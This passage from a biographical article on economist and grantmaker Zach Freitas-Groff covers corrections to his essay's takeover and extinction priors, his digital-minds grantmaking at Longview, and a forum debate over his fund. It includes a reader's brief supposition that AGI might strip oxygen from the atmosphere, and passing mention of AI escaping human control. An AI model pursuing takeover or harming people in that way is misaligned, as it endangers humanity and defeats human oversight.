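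For the chance that AI kills 8 billion people, the geometric mean (0.139%) is higher than the maximum (0.104%). This error arose because he multiplied the means by five to convert them from ten years to fifty, but left the maximum unchanged.

A third apparent error affects a headline figure. The geometric mean for takeover after fifty years is given as 26%, but it should lie between the ten-year figure of 0.8% and the eventual figure of 3.3%. Omitting the species class, the one he trusted most, gives a figure close to 26%. With the mean corrected, the averages for takeover probably run from a few per cent to somewhat above 16%, a wider and lower range than he reported. Takeover would still look much more likely than extinction, since even 1% is about thirty times 0.03%.

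The evidence on AI systems was thin in 2023 and is now dated. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people, and probably fewer than ten. None of the statistical distributions he tried fit the data, and he called his extrapolations to 8 billion deaths tenuous. The economic forecasts relied largely on a 2017 report about automation. AI systems are far more capable now, so neither the incident data nor the report describes them well. This matters little for the extinction prior, because he gave the AI systems class a low weight there. It matters more for takeover, where AI's share of the economy is the largest entry in the column.

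The incident data led him to a point he had not really considered before, that risk accumulates as more developers deploy systems. About 11% of major AI companies had reported a critical incident, meaning one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious national disruption. His figures fit a group of nine companies. If each has an independent 1 in 9 chance of such an incident, the chance of at least one is 1 − (8/9)⁹, or about 65%. Real companies copy each other's methods, so their risks are not independent, as he acknowledged.

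### Readers' objections and the prize

When Freitas-Groff posted the essay on the forum, one reader suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. They competed with our ancestors for much the same food and territory, as AI might compete with us. Freitas-Groff had already considered this, and thought modern humans might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 *Homo* species, the Neanderthals, a rate of roughly 6%. The estimate was very uncertain and close to his other species estimates, so he left it out and gave the species class more weight instead.

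Another reader worried that the priors would create a false sense of security. This reader found Freitas-Groff's own reasons for doubting his comparisons overwhelming, because AGI could threaten all carbon-based life, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to protect its machines. That is an argument for a large update from the prior, and a reader who remembers only "0.03% to 4%" could easily miss that the essay allows for one.

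A third reader asked whether he had become more worried about people losing control of their resources and institutions. He replied that the 5% to 60% range referred to how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do. If people decide what those systems do, humans would keep their autonomy even if AI were extremely important. He roughly guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over 10% of our future, about what he had thought before. Writing the essay had made him think AI mattered more, and extinction was less likely, than he had believed. Even so, his final probabilities for all these outcomes were higher than the priors he had published.

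His second prize was worth $37,500. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions and cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and that a different panel might reasonably have chosen others. The judges' own estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, had ranged from about 5% to 50%. Freitas-Groff's mean estimates for extinction fall below that range, but extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe.

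Some readers took the results to mean that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI, and one was "really quite upset". Schukraft replied under the forum version of the announcement that the entries had not changed the judges' views much. The contest had looked for the best challenges to the funder's outlook, so it was no surprise that the winners were "more skeptical of AI risks than we are".

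## AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, up to 2026

Freitas-Groff was working at Longview Philanthropy by December 2024. His public biographies give no start date, but he was still a job candidate at Stanford in November 2023, so he probably joined between those dates.

His first known title at Longview was Senior Programme Associate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as zdgroff, he described the job as investigating grants in AI and "long-term wellbeing", including exploring new programmes that might benefit future generations. His profile still listed that title after he posted a funding announcement in May 2025. Later that year, Longview apparently called him an AI Programme Officer, at first without naming a speciality. The latest evidence of his role is from mid-2026, when whoever reposted his *New funding opportunity on digital minds from Longview* on LessWrong called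 him "Longview's lead on digital minds".

### What a grant investigation involves

Longview finds projects for donors to support. Some donors give directly on its advice, and others pay into funds that its staff manage. In November 2025, *Should you donate through funds* (suryanshm, aog and Sim, 2025) put the total that Longview had directed at over $140 million. Longview directed more than $50 million of that to over 50 projects in 2025, according to its *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025).

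When a grantmaker investigates a group, donors don't have to study its budget and track record themselves, or work out whether someone else would have paid anyway. In its *Request for Proposals* for 2025, Longview Philanthropy asked applicants for a short proposal, a budget, CVs and an explanation of what they would do if Longview turned them down. The grantmakers looked mainly at how much good the project could do if it went well, the applicants' record and interest in the subject, and the cost. Like Freitas-Groff's study of referendums, these decisions depend partly on what would have happened otherwise.

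Longview also ran a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants that year. Grantees needed a public case that would appeal to many kinds of donors. Longview also asked whether a group would benefit from being able to show it was independent of large funders and industry. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) reviewed the fund on behalf of Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving. Giving What We Can recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own catastrophic risks fund.

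In 2026 Longview announced that it was closing the fund because it is better placed to advise major donors. The notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, lists Freitas-Groff as one of the fund's four managers. The closure will make his work harder for outsiders to follow, because Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors instead of publishing them.

### European policy and outside roles

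There is little public record of Freitas-Groff's work on AI governance in the European Union. Some of the public fund's 2025 grantees worked on the governance of advanced AI in Europe, but Longview does not say which of its staff investigated them. His two specialities overlap in the code of practice under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which includes risks to non-human welfare among those that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. The Digital Minds Newsletter links this to recommendations from people at the animal groups Anima International and Sentient Futures, the researcher Adrià Moret and others, but does not mention Freitas-Groff.

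He has also had a research affiliation at the University of Texas at Austin. The Population Wellbeing Initiative's *People* still lists him as a research associate, but other entries there describe jobs due to start in 2022 or 2023, so the listing is weak evidence that he is still there. His Bluesky biography still named the university in November 2025. Longview's staff page does not mention the university.

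His place on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities to donors, is better documented. ACE's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2021) shows him on the board in June 2021, and its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2025) shows him as vice chairperson in April 2025. In November 2025, Freitas-Groff wrote that he was nearing the end of his second term. He attended the board meeting on 25 January 2026 as an ordinary member (ACE, *Board of Directors Meeting*, 2026). A week later, ACE began looking for three new board members (*ACE board member application 2026*). This fits with his leaving the board, but no record confirms that he has.

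### Digital minds

The term "digital minds" covers several possibilities that are easily confused. A conscious system has some kind of experience. A sentient one, in the usual sense, has experiences that feel good or bad. A system has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, and philosophers disagree about whether that requires consciousness. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is sentient.

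If AI systems can suffer and people ignore it, the harm could be enormous, because companies can run a great many copies of one system. If AI systems can't suffer, people who believe they can may lose money or come to psychological harm. Sympathy for AI systems could also get in the way of measures that make AI safer.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in current systems and that developers should avoid creating the illusion of it. Robert Long, a philosopher who works on AI welfare, answered that the research Suleyman cited finds no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. The two disagree less than it seems, because Suleyman was discussing today's systems and Long was discussing what companies could build next. Mark MacCarthy posed a more direct challenge to grantmakers in a Brookings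 Institution article, where he argued that other problems have a better claim on scarce resources.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

On 28 May 2025 Freitas-Groff announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, a funding programme that Longview hosted with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The Digital Minds Newsletter described it as the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Applications closed on 9 July. The Navigation Fund later transferred its part of the work to the Astera Institute.

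The funding had three tracks. Research fellowships were mainly for people with doctorates in technical subjects such as computer science and neuroscience. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered salaries of $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university, or stipends of $80,000 to $125,000 paid directly. Career transition fellowships paid living costs for people moving into the field, including students, AI researchers and founders of charities. The third track was for applied projects, such as new organisations, conferences, and ideas for governing a society with conscious AI.

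Writing as zdgroff, he explained in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025) why he had come to think this work was worth funding. He had wondered about AI sentience for about as long as he had read about transformative AI. Until recently, though, he had seen little to do beyond philosophy of mind and perhaps some ethics, and he doubted that either would get far. He now thought researchers could do practical work, such as checking an AI system's design against existing theories of consciousness or testing whether a model can report accurately on its own internal states. He also pointed to growing interest in the subject. Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its report on the Claude 4 models to whether those models might matter morally.

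He gave three personal reasons: only a few dozen people worked full-time on these questions, society might soon create large numbers of systems whose nature nobody understands, and early decisions about them might last. He wrote that future AI systems could descend directly from today's models, and that policies and political institutions can last a long time.

The last point is similar to his finding that policies which narrowly pass tend to stay in force for decades. But he studied laws, most of them decided by voters, so the finding is weak evidence about design choices inside AI companies. Persistence also makes it more harmful to write rules too early, which is a reason to fund research before legislation, roughly as the Consortium did.

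He also took what he called an "outside view", much as he had in his essay on AGI. He argued that past societies have held badly mistaken values, so people should be careful with digital minds even if they can't say exactly what might go wrong.

Freitas-Groff wrote that there was "no particular reason" why he should be one of a few grantmakers in this area, because he was an economist with "no background in philosophy or computer science". He had taken it on because it was important and so few others had. He described the strategy as "hits-based", which means backing a variety of promising approaches in the expectation that a few will succeed. This makes it less important for a grantmaker to know in advance which theory of consciousness is right, but he still needs to recognise good researchers in subjects he has not studied.

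Longview did not say in its announcements how much the Consortium awarded or to whom. The nearest figure is the roughly $2.5 million of projects that had passed Longview's checks but still lacked money when the Consortium closed. It comes from Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a listing on a grant-search site that reproduces Longview's description of a new fund for the same work.

The listing also gives examples of work Longview hoped to support: placements at mentorship programmes such as MATS and Future Impact Group, help for the non-profit Eleos AI in assessing models, book tours, message testing, and early planning for a think tank. Longview also wanted to help policy professionals in the UK and the EU move into the field.

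### A dispute over the Digital Sentience Fund

Freitas-Groff manages the Digital Sentience Fund, a private Longview fund for donors who give more than $100,000. In a comment on a Longview fundraising post on 19 November 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund. He expected the Digital Sentience Fund to pay for miscellaneous research and "unfocused field-building", meaning efforts to bring more people into a subject. He thought a funder should start from the long-term outcome it wants, such as a good future if AI does not seize control, and work backwards to what would help now. He said he held this view weakly and had not looked closely.

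Freitas-Groff replied the next day that this was his goal too, although the fund's projects have to bear fairly directly on the wellbeing of AI systems. He also cares about preventing an AI takeover, but gives that less weight when he chooses grants. He defended broad recruitment on practical grounds. The work that Stein-Perlman wanted requires lawyers, engineers and researchers who mostly don't exist yet. A funder can choose between fields such as machine learning and law, and can suggest topics, but the new specialists decide what to work on.

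He then gave a rough breakdown of recent spending from the fund and from donations Longview had advised on. About 50% went to field-building, 40% to research, a bit more than 10% to work with AI labs, and 10% to other things, such as communications and preparatory policy work. The rounded figures add up to more than 100%.

He estimated that perhaps 10% of the field-building and 25% of the research concerned the role of AI minds in society, including trade with them, which is about 15% of the money (0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 25%). Most of the rest of the field-building and research was about understanding AI minds. These figures partly support Stein-Perlman's description of the fund, though Freitas-Groff said he most wanted to expand the work on society and the work with labs.

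Stein-Perlman was only partly reassured. He feared recruits would focus on whether today's AI systems are conscious, or how to make them better off in the short term, and never ask what kinds of minds might eventually fill the universe. If so, he thought, the field-building would be worth roughly nothing. He later added that he didn't know of any great opportunities Freitas-Groff was missing.

Another commenter, Derek Shiller, found the distinction odd. He expected a political decision to determine which minds people build in large numbers, and thought the best preparation was a community that was known for good research and had built trust with the people involved. On that view, asking whether near-future AI systems are conscious is part of the long-term work. Stein-Perlman answered that most people who enter the field never think about the far future.

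The two sides disagree about what newcomers will do once they enter the field, and neither offered evidence. Longview does try to select for people who understand how the subject interacts with catastrophic or existential risk from AI, and described its ideal applicants this way in both its 2025 and 2026 calls. The first fellows' choices of what to work on should make it clearer whether that is enough.

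In forum comments, Freitas-Groff gave another reason for caring about the quality of the future as well as human survival. He wrote that a future in which civilisation survives seems good to him, but not robustly so. He suspected that improving the future is not much harder than reducing extinction risk, and named understanding digital minds and designing political processes for them as plausible ways to improve the future.

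### The 2026 call for proposals

Longview opened another round in 2026, replacing "digital sentience" with "digital minds" in the title of its request for proposals. It closed the round on 24 July, after extending the deadline by two weeks. The round again had three tracks. Grants for applied work would typically start at $50,000 to $2 million. Research fellowships would pay up to $150,000 a year, up from $125,000 in 2025, and were now open to people with doctorates in medicine. Career development fellowships would support a few months to a year of training. The request gave no total budget.

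zdgroff, in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), wrote that much of what he wanted was the same as the year before, but set out some changes. The first concerned valence, which is whether an experience feels good or bad, and preferences. He thought researchers had neglected both in favour of the question of whether AI systems are conscious at all. Proof that a system was conscious would not tell anyone how to treat it well, because they would still need to know what it experiences as good or bad.

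He also wanted more research into when and why language models' self-reports are accurate. A model learns from human writing, so it can produce a convincing description of pain whether or not it feels any. Its reports are useful evidence only if they depend in the right way on what is happening inside the model. Freitas-Groff saw a lot of progress on this in the previous year and wanted a "vibrant debate" about what the findings mean.

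Freitas-Groff thought trade and other interactions between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were more important because agents had become more autonomous. People had discussed the dangers to humans, but he wanted more thought about how these interactions affect the agents' own interests, if they have any.

Finally, he had become relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI that has moral status or merely seems to. Longview's suggested topics included citizens' assemblies, outside auditors and "if-then" commitments, in which a company or government promises to act if certain evidence appears. He had also recently become interested in how religious communities will approach the subject. Around the same time, Pope Leo XIV addressed AI consciousness in an encyclical, as the newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reported.

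These changes were mostly shifts of emphasis, since the 2025 call had already described an "urgent need" for research on valence and mentioned self-reports and trade between humans and AI. The governance suggestions changed more. Longview's 2025 list of possible topics included economic or political rights for AI, but the 2026 list left those out and added duties to uphold the law.

In the 2026 call, Longview also asked whether an AI system has anything like an identity and, if so, whether that identity lies in the character it plays, the trained numbers that make up the model, or the hardware. The answer might determine whether a thousand simultaneous conversations involve one mind or a thousand. Longview also wanted studies of measures that companies had already introduced, including whether those measures create unintended risks. One example was Anthropic's decision to let its models end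 some conversations. Longview was less likely to fund philosophy of mind with no bearing on such questions.

In the November exchange, Freitas-Groff guessed that Longview would emphasize law and trade more in a future round, and the 2026 call fits that guess. Longview Philanthropy's *Austin Smith* shows that Longview had a second grantmaker on the subject by then. Good Ventures, the main funder behind Coefficient Giving, also appeared open to supporting work on digital minds, which it had earlier declined to do. Money may therefore be less scarce than when Freitas-Groff started, but Longview still considered the small number of people in the field the main bottleneck.

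### Remarks on alignment and AGI

Freitas-Groff has said less in public about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. On 1 March 2025, after visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote on Bluesky that he had heard of more partial fixes than ever before, though he did not name them. He said he would feel "pretty optimistic" if developers adopted many of them, and asked how far the problem was now one of getting known good ideas used. He had studied a similar question at Northwestern, whether people act on good evidence.

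He has been cautious about how quickly AI will transform the world. In April 2025 he called one account of AI escaping human control the most compelling he had come across, but thought parts of it happened too fast to be easily believable. In a forum comment he gave a more than 50% chance that AGI's impact will either take over ten years to arrive or be less radical than many people expect.

When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on AGI, Freitas-Groff said he was disappointed, even though he now worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of a strong form of longtermism. He thought the question of which cause matters most was too uncertain for effective altruism's central organisations to commit to one, especially an organisation that attracts people by appealing to a general wish to do good.
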